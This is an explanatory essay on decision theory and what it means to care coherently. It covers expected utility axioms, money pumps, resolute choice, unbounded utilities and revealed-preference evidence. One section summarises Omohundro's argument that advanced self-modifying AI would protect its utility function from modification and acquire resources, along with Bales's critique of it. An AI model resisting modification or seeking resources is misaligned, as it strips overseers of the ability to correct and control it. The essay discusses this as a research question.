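# What it means for an agent to care coherently, and what humans care about

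## Caring, preference and utility: the terms of the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires fit together and bear on its choices. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory represents what an agent wants as a ranking of options and, if the ranking is orderly enough, as numbers called utilities. Economists and game theorists commonly assume that agents choose whatever gives them the highest utility on average. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether utilities capture what we ordinarily mean by caring about something.

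A parent who wants her child to be safe, and not merely to believe it, would refuse a pill that left her calm and certain of the child's safety whatever happened to the child. She would put up with years of worry if that kept the child out of danger. Can a formal model of preference represent a concern that is about the child and not about her own state of mind? And are people's concerns steady enough for any such model to represent? The second question is partly empirical, and the evidence has long posed problems for the standard theory. Researchers began to doubt in the mid-twentieth century that the theory describes how people choose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* reports that psychologists and economists have added many experimental challenges since the mid-1960s.

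### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

A preference relation records, for any two options, which one an agent ranks higher or whether the agent ranks them equally. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written A ∼ B. The relation contains only comparisons between options, so it does not include statements such as "she values her child's safety".

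A good deal therefore depends on what counts as an outcome. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* make the point with a cup of tea: someone who wants tea wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe would not satisfy the desire. Desires aim at states of the world. For the parent, three such states will do:

- K: the child is safe and the parent knows it.
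- W: the child is safe and the parent worries all the same.
- F: the child is in danger and the parent believes her safe.

The parent ranks K ≻ W ≻ F. Someone who wanted only the comforting belief would rank K ∼ F ≻ W. The formalism can represent this difference only because the outcomes include the child's actual situation. If the options were the parent's experiences alone, K and F would be the same option, and the parent could not prefer one to the other. An agent could have values about only its own observations, but *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the attempt to define mathematically what an agent is), calls this a "fairly impoverished" kind of value.

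Most of the parent's real decisions turn on chances, such as whether to let the child cycle to school. Decision theorists model these with lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities; pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

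EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Averages of this kind are meaningful only if the numbers represent how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two even gambles, one with prizes of utility 2 and 4 and the other with prizes of utility 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. If the numbers represent only the order, we can replace the 5 with a 10, since that prize still ranks highest, but then the second gamble averages 5 and comes out ahead.

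### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get those distances out of preferences alone, in work they published in 1944. They considered an agent with preferences over lotteries and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). The agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The ranking never runs in a circle.
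- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some mix of the better and the worse option is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged.

Each of the four has critics. Continuity, for instance, implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars, and many people deny this. The encyclopedia counters that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which is just such a gamble. Similarly, a parent may say that no convenience is worth any risk to her child and then drive the child to a birthday party, which carries some risk.

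The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them. It also assumes that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equal to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities. An agent's preferences then satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The proof constructs the function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, the agent ranks every outcome in between equal to some mix of the best and worst, and the chance of the best outcome in that mix is the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a lottery with its equivalent mix, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers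 whichever lottery has the higher one.

The encyclopedia's own example has three holidays in it. Someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. We vary the odds until she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two, and this happens when the lottery gives Cardiff with probability 3/4. Then

u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

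The number constrains her preferences in choices she has not yet faced. A coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 3/8, so if she satisfies the axioms she must prefer a 2/5 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to that coin flip. The scale is arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and her preferences between lotteries would be the same. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way: the zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but the ratio of any two temperature differences is the same on both scales.

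The procedure also works for the parent. Suppose she is indifferent between W for certain and a lottery with a 95 per cent chance of K and a 5 per cent chance of F. If K has utility 1 and F has utility 0, then W has utility 0.95. Losing her peace of mind while the child stays safe lowers her utility by 0.05. Going from there to a child in danger lowers it by another 0.95, even though she gets her peace of mind back. So far as the mathematics goes, a utility function can represent a concern for the child herself and how it compares with the parent's concern for her own comfort.

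An agent that satisfies the axioms "behaves as if" it were maximising expected utility, as Levine (2026) puts it in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The theorem does not show that anything in the parent's head computes these numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can take utilities as basic and derive from them what an agent should prefer, or take preferences as basic and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences, so it would be a mistake to cite K's high utility as the reason the parent prefers it.

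Utilities also don't measure how intensely anyone cares in absolute terms. Two people may share every preference, including preferences over lotteries, even if one finds some outcomes excellent and others torture while the other finds nothing very exciting. The same utility function represents both. A devoted parent and a tepid one could have identical utilities, if the tepid one were equally tepid about everything else.

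### Utility, pleasure and welfare

The word "utility" can be confusing because its meaning has changed. Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people seek pleasure, and they used "utility" to mean an amount of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the change to critics such as Vilfredo Pareto, who argued in the 1900s that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. When von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back numbers that measure the distance between options, they derived them from preferences rather than from pleasure.

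Utility in this sense covers whatever moves the agent, including appetite, moral commitment, terror and love. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a mother who knowingly accepts hardship to benefit her children. Her choice may raise her expected utility even though it lowers her pleasure. A hedonist who argues that such a mother must, deep down, expect the sacrifice to make her feel better may be right, but that is a claim about what mothers want and doesn't follow from the definition of utility.

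Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her, is a third concept. The same notes describe a person whose abusive partner has manipulated her into doing things that degrade her. Doing them may serve her strongest desire, which is to please him, and so may maximise her utility, but it is still bad for her. Some philosophers define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences, usually after some filtering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, this view faces a difficulty because our choices reflect concerns for other people, for justice and for tradition, so we cannot tie preference closely to both choice and the chooser's own welfare. The parent's preference for her child's safety shows plainly in her choices, but it is not mainly about her own welfare.

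### Stated, revealed and reflective preference

So far we have taken the preference relation as given. In practice, someone has to find out what a person prefers, and different methods can give different answers. Suppose a man who has smoked for twenty years tells his doctor that he would rather not smoke. This is his stated preference, meaning what he says he prefers or would choose. Yet he buys a packet every morning, though he could walk past the shop. His revealed preference, the ranking we infer from what he chooses, therefore puts smoking above not smoking. His reflective preference is what he would prefer if he thought the matter through calmly, with all the relevant information and without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Richard Arneson calls preferences of this sort "ideally considered". We might guess that on reflection the smoker would prefer not to smoke, but he might instead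 decide that cigarettes are worth the risks.

Each of the three is an imperfect guide to what he cares about. People misdescribe themselves, and it is unclear whether to treat his remark to the doctor as a report on his own mind or as one more piece of behaviour. Choices depend on beliefs as well as desires, so if he thought cigarettes were harmless, we could learn little from his morning purchase about how he values his health. Reflective preferences are idealised, and there is no easy way to work them out from a person's actual preferences and circumstances.

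The choice among the three also affects how demanding the axioms are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping mental states from the theory. If preference is choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to take one of two options will take one. If preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, completeness is a substantive demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory raises the question of whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone forced to fund one of the two programmes would choose one, but might have no view about which was better.

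### Three senses of "coherent"

To call someone's concerns coherent can mean at least three things, and arguments in this area often slide from one to another.

Coherence can mean that a person's preferences are free of contradiction. In *Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined a judgement as consistent if at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities makes it true. By this test, some combinations of preferences that look contradictory are consistent. For example, a man who prefers death to dishonour can also prefer escaping death to escaping dishonour. Suppose he means to kill himself if dishonoured, so that there is only one chance in a hundred that he is dishonoured and lives, and suppose the other three combinations are equally likely. Jeffrey gave a utility of −100 to living in dishonour, 0 to dying dishonoured, 1 to dying with honour and 10 to living with honour.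 The average utility is then 0.5 if the man is dead and −2.9 if he is dishonoured, so he prefers death to dishonour. But the average is 6.8 if he is alive and only 5.5 if he is not dishonoured, because if he is alive he almost certainly has his honour too.

"Coherent" can also mean that an agent can't be exploited. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay for each trade around this circle and end up poorer, which decision theorists call a money pump.

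It can also mean directed at something, as the parent's concern is directed at her child. This sense is closest to ordinary talk of caring, and the axioms do not guarantee it. An agent that is indifferent between all options cares about nothing, yet it satisfies all four axioms. A constant function represents its preferences, and no trade can leave it worse off by its own ranking. Conversely, a parent devoted to her child may still prefer one school to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and we would not conclude that she does not care about the child.

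Direction is also harder to infer from behaviour than the other two. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs. A parent who refuses a vaccine for her child may be indifferent to the child's safety, or may care about it a great deal and believe the vaccine is dangerous.

### Six views

Theorists who share this vocabulary disagree about what it means to care coherently. Many decision theorists hold that it means maximising expected utility, since an agent that violates the axioms can lose by its own standards. Those who follow Samuelson take what an agent cares about to be a pattern in its choices, which need not have anything mental behind it. Some researchers in agent foundations hold that an agent cares about the things in its model of the world, including things it can only infer, such as a child's safety. Critics of the completeness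 axiom maintain that an agent may leave some pairs of options unranked without being incoherent. Other philosophers, drawing on Arneson's idea of ideally considered preferences, identify what we care about with what we would endorse after informed and careful reflection. Some philosophers and psychologists think that preferences are partly made in the act of choosing; Robert Nozick wrote in 1981 that reasons do not have fixed weights beforehand and that a person gives them their weights in deciding.

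## The view that caring coherently means maximising expected utility

Defenders of this view begin with the fact that people have limited money and time for the things they care about. A parent, for example, cares about her child's safety and schooling, other people, and her own sleep. Unless she trades these off at consistent rates, she could rearrange the same money and time to get more of one without getting less of any other. An agent that trades at consistent rates chooses as if it were maximising a utility function.

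The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defines exploitation as losing resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". This definition judges the agent by its own values, so nobody has to tell it what to want. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in the Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. We can't use logic to show that pineapple pizza is better than mushroom, but we may still be able to use it to fault someone who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion.

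### Paying to go in circles

In Omohundro's example of such a cycle, an agent prefers Memphis (A) to New York (B), New York to Chicago (C), and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose the agent starts in Memphis and will pay at least one cent to move to a city it prefers.

| Where the agent is | Where it pays a cent to go | Preference behind the trade | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis (A) | Chicago (C) | C ≻ A | 1 cent |
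| Chicago (C) | New York (B) | B ≻ C | 2 cents |
| New York (B) | Memphis (A) | A ≻ B | 3 cents |

The agent is back in Memphis with three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will go round again, and a thousand rounds will cost it $30. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan does better in at least one case and worse in none. Here, staying in Memphis was the better plan. The cents can also stand for time or petrol, so the agent can lose even if nobody is cheating it.

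The agent might ask why losing three cents should matter more than making three trades it considered improvements. But it also prefers having more money in Memphis to having less. It therefore prefers each step of the journey to staying put, but prefers where it started to where it ended up. Defenders of the view say the incoherence is this conflict between its preferences, and the lost money only makes it easy to see.

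A more practical reply is that the agent could look ahead. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard pump works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. Suppose that refusing a trade ends the offers. An agent that reasons backwards from the last trade knows that going to New York will end with it back in Memphis, three cents poorer. It prefers Chicago to that, so it accepts the first trade and refuses the second. It stays in Chicago, one cent poorer but better off by its own ranking than when it started. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, lists foresight among the objections that lead people to dismiss such arguments, but maintains that compelling money pumps exist for transitivity, independence and completeness. Critics of completeness dispute the last.

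### A consistent price for a life

Few people have cyclic preferences about cities, but many object to trading some things off at all. Arbital describes an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator called Robert, who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question.

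Yet the other needs include equipment that saves lives. Suppose Robert's hospital has two departments with $10 million each, and he cares only about how many people they save between them. One department pays $500,000 for each life it saves and the other pays $100,000, so together they save 20 + 100 = 120 people. If he moves $5 million from the first department to the second, and the second still has patients it can save at the same cost, they save 10 + 150 = 160. By paying two prices for a life, he was letting forty people die whom he could have saved with the same money. Refusing to name a price would not have helped, because his spending would still have implied two different prices.

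If Robert saves as many people as he can, there must be some price per life below which he takes every option and above which he rejects every option. The essay qualifies this for large options, since a very good one may cost more than his whole budget. More than one price may fit his choices. If he accepts everything under $500,000 a life, rejects everything over $600,000 and is offered nothing in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit equally well.

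He may also value some lives more than others. Suppose he gives up saving eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere gives up saving one child to save two old people. If he makes the second trade twice, he saves the same number of children as at the start and four fewer old people. No fixed ratio between the value of a child's life and an old person's is consistent with both trades. Any fixed ratio would have avoided the loss, so avoiding it is no reason to prefer one ratio over another. The same reasoning applies to a parent who spends a great deal on a safer car seat but won't buy a cheap smoke alarm that would protect her child more. She does care about the child, but she could protect the child better with the same money.

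Consistent rates of exchange give an agent utilities, but they don't show that it should multiply those utilities by probabilities. One argument for doing so is that an agent that weights uncertain outcomes in some other way can accept a certain loss. Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. We offer it 0.8 apples if a coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, and it ends up with 0.8 of an apple however the coin lands. Arbital describes demonstrations like this as intuitive arguments, not proofs. For a proof, it cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, according to which any rule for acting on observations either matches the choices of an agent that updates probabilities in the standard way or does strictly worse than such an agent.

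### Independence and resolute choice

The independence axiom allows an expected utility to be a simple weighted sum. Many people violate it, most famously in the Allais choices, a pair of questions about large cash prizes. Arbital's argument against violating it involves a series of choices over time and applies equally well to a parent choosing a school.

Suppose a mother can apply to only one school at a time. The village school will certainly take her child. The city school is better, but it accepts only nine in ten applications, and if hers fails the child goes to a poor school. If she knew the family was staying in the area, she would prefer the village school because it is certain. But there is an even chance that her employer will send the family abroad, in which case neither application matters. While that is undecided, she can't be certain of a place anyway, and she prefers to apply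 to the city school. This pair of preferences violates independence, because the same chance of going abroad is mixed into both options.

She pays a £10 fee to move her application from the village school to the city school. If the family turns out to be staying, she pays another £10 to move it back, which leaves her with her original application and £20 less. If the family goes abroad, she has spent £10 for nothing. In both cases she would have done better to leave the application where it was.

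If she had foresight, she wouldn't pay the first fee, because she would know that she was going to change her mind. But *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes a variant that makes agents with foresight lose money too. To adapt it to the schools, suppose her application starts at the city school. She knows that if the family stays she will pay £10 to move it to the village school, and she doesn't currently want that to happen. The city school offers to make her application final for £10, and she pays. She could have left the application where it was and kept her £10.

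The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a policy of this sort, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent picks the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even if a later step looks wrong when the time comes. The resolute parent decides now to keep the application at the city school, and she pays no fees. She can escape preference cycles similarly, by resolving never to make the trade that would complete one.

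Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The usual objection to it is a dilemma. Suppose the family is staying and the parent keeps to her plan. If she still prefers the village school, she is turning down something she wants, at a price she would gladly pay, because of a decision she made before she had the news. If she no longer prefers it, then making the plan has changed her preferences, and she no longer has the ones that violated independence. Russell and Isaacs object that a resolute agent uses decision theory only once, to pick the plan.

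But the resolute parent needn't be confused about what she wants if a plan can give her a reason to act in the way a promise does. People often keep promises when they would rather not, and we don't usually think them irrational for it. She is still in a worse position than someone who satisfies independence, because she has to hold herself to a plan, while that person can act on their own preferences at each step and lose nothing.

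Russell and Isaacs report that some philosophers reject the comparison between plans because they think rationality applies only to an agent at a single time. On this view, a person's choices on Monday and on Friday are like the moves of two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still leave each other worse off. The parent's loss of £20 is then bad luck. Russell and Isaacs reply that the question is which choices an agent endorses, which is itself a question about the agent at a single time.

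They also give an argument from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius that needs no fees or trades. Suppose the parent has a friend with exactly her beliefs and utilities. The friend finds out whether the family is going abroad and isn't allowed to tell her, but can advise her which school to apply to. It seems obvious that she should take the advice. If the family is staying, the friend will recommend the village school, and if it isn't, the friend will have no view. So the friend will never recommend the city school, where the parent wants to apply. By applying there, she would reject the advice of someone who shares her concerns and knows more than she does, whatever that person had learned. This argument is harder to answer than the one about fees, because a resolute parent goes against her friend's advice just as a wavering one does.

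### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

Omohundro used these arguments to predict how advanced AI would behave. Markets and evolution put agents under pressure to remove only the irrationalities that competitors are currently exploiting. But an AI system that can modify itself would consider every possible vulnerability and have a reason to remove each one, unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit, it would maximise expected utility. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any such system would also protect its utility function from modification and try to acquire resources.

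The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three claims: that anyone can exploit an agent that violates one of the four axioms, that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as cognitively capable as humans) will not be open to such exploitation, and that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do. He thinks all three are false as stated, but that a weaker version of each may be true.

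Bales thinks the claim about the axioms fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk of C, a 1 per cent risk, or any smaller risk. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so it has no guaranteed loss, even if the spending looks extravagant. Gustafsson likewise found only something close to a money pump for continuity. A parent who would accept no risk to her child for any convenience might be impractical, but no series of trades would prove her incoherent. Bales suggests that theorists could drop continuity, since formal models without it exist, or keep it as a simplifying assumption. Dropping it leaves a theory that places fewer constraints on behaviour.

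He argues against the prediction that AI will be unexploitable on the grounds that removing inconsistencies may take more effort than it is worth. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards evidently manage despite this. A cycle does harm only if events happen to lead the agent round it, or if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the means. A swindler can usually find an easier method, such as lying. Consistency also takes effort and computing power that could go into, say, understanding the stock market, and full consistency across a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. An AI with a cycle in its preferences might even have reason to avoid building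 a successor that lacks the cycle. If the AI prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will spend resources on replacing C with A, which the AI regards as worse than useless.

Bales concludes that competition and training will push AI systems towards behaving like maximisers, particularly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a real danger, though how close they will come is uncertain. Any behaviour maximises some utility function if we can put anything into the function, so to predict what an AI system will do we must first say what it is likely to want. Its goals may be simple, or may resemble those that current training methods produce. Bales recommends using expected utility theory alongside game theory and more informal accounts of goals.

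These criticisms are mostly about forecasting, and a cycle that nobody exploits is still a conflict in the agent's ranking. But his point about the resources consistency takes also counts against the argument from scarcity, because those same scarce resources are needed for everything else. A parent who spent every weekend working out exactly how much road safety she would trade for fire safety would have less time to look after her child. She would serve what she cares about better by stopping well short of perfect consistency. Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation.

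### Caring without limit

The lotteries discussed so far have a finite number of outcomes. Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes raise a new difficulty for agents whose utilities have no upper limit. An agent needn't have strange concerns to have such utilities. For example, someone who thinks that each additional life saved is as important as the one before has them.

The difficulty comes from an old puzzle, the St Petersburg lottery. We flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance that the first head comes on flip n is 2⁻ⁿ, and in that case the agent gets an outcome with utility 2ⁿ. For the person who counts every life equally, that could mean saving 2ⁿ people. The expected utility is

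½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows beyond any number.

The agent prefers this lottery to every outcome it can yield, so whatever it wins, it will wish it still had the ticket. For example, a shortened lottery that stops after nine flips, and gives nothing if no head has appeared, has an expected utility of 9, so the agent prefers it to the outcome with utility 8. The full lottery is at least as good as the shortened one however the coin lands, and better if the first head comes after the ninth flip, so the agent prefers the full lottery to both. The same argument works for any other outcome, because with enough flips the shortened lottery's expected utility exceeds the outcome's utility.

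Russell and Isaacs show how this leads to a sure loss. Lin values each extra dollar as much as the last, without limit, and she has a ticket for a St Petersburg lottery that pays in dollars. A stranger across town offers her $100 and a ticket for a separate but identical lottery in exchange for hers. The $100 would more than cover the $50 return trip, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own lottery hasn't been drawn yet, so her ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum. She keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, even a billion dollars, so she was certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

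If Lin is making a mistake, it has the same form as the parent's with the schools, because her preferences after the news reliably conflict with her preferences before it. Russell and Isaacs argue that anyone who accepts independence because of such cases should also accept an extension of it, Countable Independence. Under this principle, if we mix infinitely many lotteries in fixed proportions and then replace each with a better one, the new mixture must be better than the old one. The St Petersburg lottery can't satisfy this, because it is a mixture of its own outcomes and also a mixture of copies of itself in the same proportions. Each copy is better than the outcome it replaces, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

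Many theorists reply that utilities must be bounded, meaning that no outcome's utility exceeds some fixed number. The prizes' utilities then can't keep doubling, so nobody can construct the lottery. It isn't enough for each extra dollar to matter less than the one before, which was Daniel Bernoulli's original solution (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The St. Petersburg Paradox*). If utility is the base-2 logarithm of money, a prize of 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars has utility 2ⁿ, and the puzzle returns.

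Russell and Isaacs agree that bounded utilities solve the problem but deny that they are the only solution. Their example is Maggie, for whom any increase in the chance of a trip to the aquarium outweighs any increase in the chance of a trip to the park. For her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, yet she avoids Lin's kind of problem. Countable Independence rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last when measured from the same starting point. Preferences that obey it may need a whole sequence of bounded numbers for each outcome. We compare these sequences as we alphabetise words, using later numbers only if the earlier ones are equal.

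A drawback of bounding utility is that the life-saver must refuse some gambles however many people they might save. Suppose the utility of saving n people is n/(n + 1,000,000). Saving a billion people then has a utility of about 0.999001, and saving more can never bring the utility up to 1. Suppose she can either save a billion people for certain or take a gamble with a 999 in 1,000 chance of saving some larger number and a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving nobody. The gamble's expected utility is less than 0.999, so she must refuse it, even if the larger number is a trillion trillion. Any other bounded formula would also lead to such refusals, though they might begin at a different number of people.

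Some writers would rather change the axioms than accept such results. The statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, and *Utility need not be bounded* replaces his axioms with a weaker set that permits unbounded utilities. Russell and Isaacs themselves see the appeal of the preferences of Methuselah, an imaginary man who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided that life was long enough. His preferences seem perfectly sensible, and they generate a St Petersburg lottery. Russell and Isaacs find cases about saving large numbers of people from harm even more troubling, and they admit that they don't know what to think.

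## The view that an agent cares about what it chooses

To judge whether a person's preferences are consistent, we first have to find out what they are. Samuelson turned to choice because he wanted to base the theory of consumer demand on what people could observe, which was what a shopper bought and at what price, rather than on how much satisfaction she felt.

A good reason for following him is that choosing means giving something up. A parent gives up nothing by saying that her child's safety comes before everything else, but if she spends £300 on a car seat, she gives up whatever else the money would have bought. The method also works for infants, animals and companies, which either can't describe what they want or may have reason to misdescribe it. On the strictest version of the view, caring more about the child than about a holiday consists in choosing the child's good over the holiday,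 or being disposed to, and the purchase isn't evidence of some further fact about the parent's mind.

### What a shopping record can show

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and prices change from one week to the next.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | What she pays | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | £10 | £8 |
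| 2 | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | £10 | £8 |

In week 1 she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit. If more fruit is always better for her, the basket she chose must have a higher utility than 4 apples and 2 pears. But by the same reasoning, her choice in week 2 implies that 4 apples and 2 pears have the higher utility. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can fit both choices.

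Economists test longer records with the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p, and suppose the shopper buys basket xᵢ at prices pᵢ. She directly reveals a preference for xᵢ over another basket xⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more (pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ). The preference is strict if xⱼ would have cost less. Her choices satisfy GARP if no cycle of these preferences includes a strict one. This means that if a chain of direct preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ must not have been cheaper than xⱼ at prices pⱼ, when she bought xⱼ.

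The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, that gives each basket she bought at least as much utility as anything else she could have afforded. So a record of prices and purchases can refute the claim that someone maximises utility.

However, more than one function can fit a record that passes the test. Suppose the shopper had £12 each week and bought 6 apples and 3 pears in week 1, and 3 apples and 6 pears in week 2. Each time the other basket would have cost £15, so there is no contradiction. If x is the number of apples and y the number of pears, both purchases fit the function u = xy and the function that takes the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. But the two functions rank some baskets she hasn't bought differently. The function xy gives 25 to five of each fruit and 24 to twelve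 apples and two pears, while the other function gives them 15 and 16. More purchases at other prices could rule out one or the other, but a finite record will always leave some comparisons undetermined.

### How consistent shoppers are

Few people pass GARP, so researchers measure how badly they fail. The usual score is the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the largest fraction of a shopper's budgets we can keep and still find a utility function that fits her choices. The shopper who bought the more expensive fruit scores 0.8. If we shrink her £10 budgets to £8, each rejected basket takes up the whole budget, so she could be indifferent between the two. Another measure is how much money a trader could make from her. He could buy each basket for £8 in the week it was cheap and sell it to her for £10 in the week she wanted it, making £4 from her total spending of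 £20.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared the same people's choice-consistency scores in a supermarket and in an experiment. They started with 6,144 customers of a chain in southern China who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, and 1,055 of them agreed to take part. In each of 22 rounds, a participant divided 100 tokens between two accounts that converted tokens into cash at different rates. Only one of the two accounts would pay out, and both were equally likely to be the one. The researchers paid one participant in ten according to their choices.

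The average score was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. In the experiment, 28.2 per cent of people had no violations, compared with 15.5 per cent in the supermarket. When the researchers simulated people who allocated their tokens at random, only 1.5 per cent scored above 0.9. But people's scores in the two settings were almost uncorrelated, and three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

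Part of the reason may be that people face different sorts of choice in an experiment and a supermarket. The researchers therefore had another 302 customers divide tokens between two accounts, divide tokens between themselves and a stranger, and spend money on ham and tomatoes. Scores on these three tasks had correlations between 0.25 and 0.41. For supermarket purchases, the correlations across foods and years were all below 0.2. People's consistency seems to carry over somewhat from one experimental task to another, but not outside the experiments.

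The high supermarket average is also weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The researchers shuffled each person's actual spending shares between months to see whether the real order was more consistent than chance. By this test, 77 per cent of people in the experiment were approximately maximising utility, but only 23 per cent in the supermarket were. Some of the supermarket violations may come from the data, since the researchers had to combine all meat into one good and all vegetables into another. Others look like ordinary changes of taste, such as a shift towards vegetables in spring.

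A high score needn't come from a settled preference. Someone who puts 50 tokens in each account every time, without looking at the exchange rates, scores a perfect 1, because her choices match those of a person who maximises u = xy. Chen and colleagues found signs of such rules of thumb. People who chose near the middle when dividing tokens between accounts were more than twice as likely as others to do so when dividing them with a stranger. This doesn't matter for predicting demand, which was Samuelson's aim, but a person who always splits her tokens evenly may just be trying to finish quickly, so we can't be sure from her choices what she cares about.

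### What people say they would pay

The best evidence for trusting choices comes from comparing them with what people say. To value something without a market price, such as a clean lake, economists often ask people what they would pay for it. They check the answers with experiments in which some people say what they would pay and others actually pay, or the same people do both. The hypothetical figure is usually higher, and economists call the difference hypothetical bias.

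Estimates of the size of this overstatement have come down. John List and Craig Gallet's 2001 meta-analysis of many such experiments put the average overstatement at a factor of about three. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found a median ratio of 1.35, with a few ratios far higher, across 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to elicit the real and hypothetical values. The average and median of data like these can differ widely. If five studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.35, 2 and 10, for example, the median is 1.35 and the average is 3.1. A later review of 77 studies by Foster and Burrows put the median overstatement at 39 per cent, according to *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*. For consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average of 21 per cent across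 115 comparisons in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, with larger gaps for more valuable products.

A person who says they would pay £12 and then pays £10 has still given an informative answer. But people mostly overstate what they would pay, as a defender of revealed preference would expect, because they can name a generous sum for a lake without having to pay it. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) found that the gap between stated and actual payments shrinks if researchers warn people about the bias beforehand, persuade them that their answers will have consequences, or ask afterwards how certain they were.

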